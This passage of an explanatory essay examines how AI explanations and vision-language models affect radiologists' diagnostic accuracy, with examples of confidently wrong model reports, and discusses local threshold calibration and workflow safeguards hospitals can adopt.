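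This is among the more encouraging results on explanations of any kind, because the participants were radiologists and the researchers assigned the displays at random. But the 12.2-point gain covers both cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases. Its explanations lead radiologists to the right answer in 18 of those that they would otherwise have got wrong, and to the wrong answer in 6 of the other 30 that they would otherwise have got right. Accuracy would rise by 12 points even though the radiologists had become worse at handling wrong advice. LMU München says the step-by-step explanations also made errors easier to recognise, but its press release gives no figure for this.

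Some written reasons allow the kind of verification that Fok and Weld describe. If a model writes that the density has a smooth edge, the radiologist can look at the edge. But a phrase like "consistent with malignancy" gives her nothing to look for.

Fluent text can also give specific details that are wrong. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows four models' answers about one radiograph with air around the lung. Two models found the air and described the edge of the collapsed lung. The other two reported no air, and one of these, HuatuoGPT-7B, also reported well-expanded lungs and no shift of the centre of the chest. These two models did not report the air on any of 432 films that showed it.

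In the invented case, a heatmap would leave the air around the left lung unmarked, whereas a written report might state that the lung is fully expanded. The radiologist could disprove that definite claim in seconds by following the edge of the lung. But the claim would also reassure her more than an unmarked area does, because it reads as though someone had looked. Whether it helps or misleads her depends on whether she checks it, and nothing in the wording of HuatuoGPT's answer would have prompted her to. Asking the model how sure it is may not help either, since many of the 16 models in a 200-case test gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

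### Changes that need no new model

Hospitals can also change how radiologists use existing software. For example, Pesapane and colleagues recommend having radiologists record their own impression before they see the AI's. But in the team's experiment, reading the image first gave hardly any protection against wrong advice.

But a recorded first reading would also show when the AI changed a radiologist's mind, which the logs in the blood clot study did not. A hospital could then give the films on which a radiologist switched to the AI's answer to a colleague who hasn't seen that answer. If radiologists switched on 30 films in 1,000, the colleague would read only those 30.

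Keeping these readings on file could also make radiologists less willing to overrule the AI. In Bernstein's study, radiologists were more willing to overrule it when they believed its result would not stay in the patient's record. The hospital could reduce this effect by using the first readings to check the software and not to judge individual radiologists, but none of these experiments tested that approach.

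The case for setting thresholds on local films is stronger. In the three-hospital chest study, a model using a threshold from another hospital missed nearly all the Stanford films that showed fluid in the lungs. With a new threshold, the same model could catch most of them.

Choosing better thresholds takes considerable work, because the hospital needs enough films that show the finding. If it has 50 and measures a detection rate of 80%, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 70% to 90%. If 5% of patients have the finding, someone has to establish the correct answer for about 1,000 films to collect those 50, and for more films if the finding is rarer. The hospital would also have to repeat this work when the maker updates the software or the X-ray machines change. Better thresholds reduce the number of errors that reach the radiologist, but they don't make individual flags easier to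 check.

Vision-language models make checking harder. *CARE-X* (2026) notes that models which write their diagnoses as free text give no score that a hospital could use to set a threshold. Lotfinia and colleagues extracted a probability from models whose inner workings are open by reading off how likely the model was to answer yes. For the systems that used the image, this probability ranked films with a given finding above films without it 66% to 76% of the time (an AUC of 0.66 to 0.76). Both classifiers in the three-hospital study had an average AUC of about 0.84 at their home hospital.

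A hospital could run the swap test on these models before relying on them. The test requires only films with a known answer for each finding, not outlines or boxes, and its results seem to carry over between hospitals. When Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the test on 1,380 questions about films from Stanford, every system fell into the same category as before.
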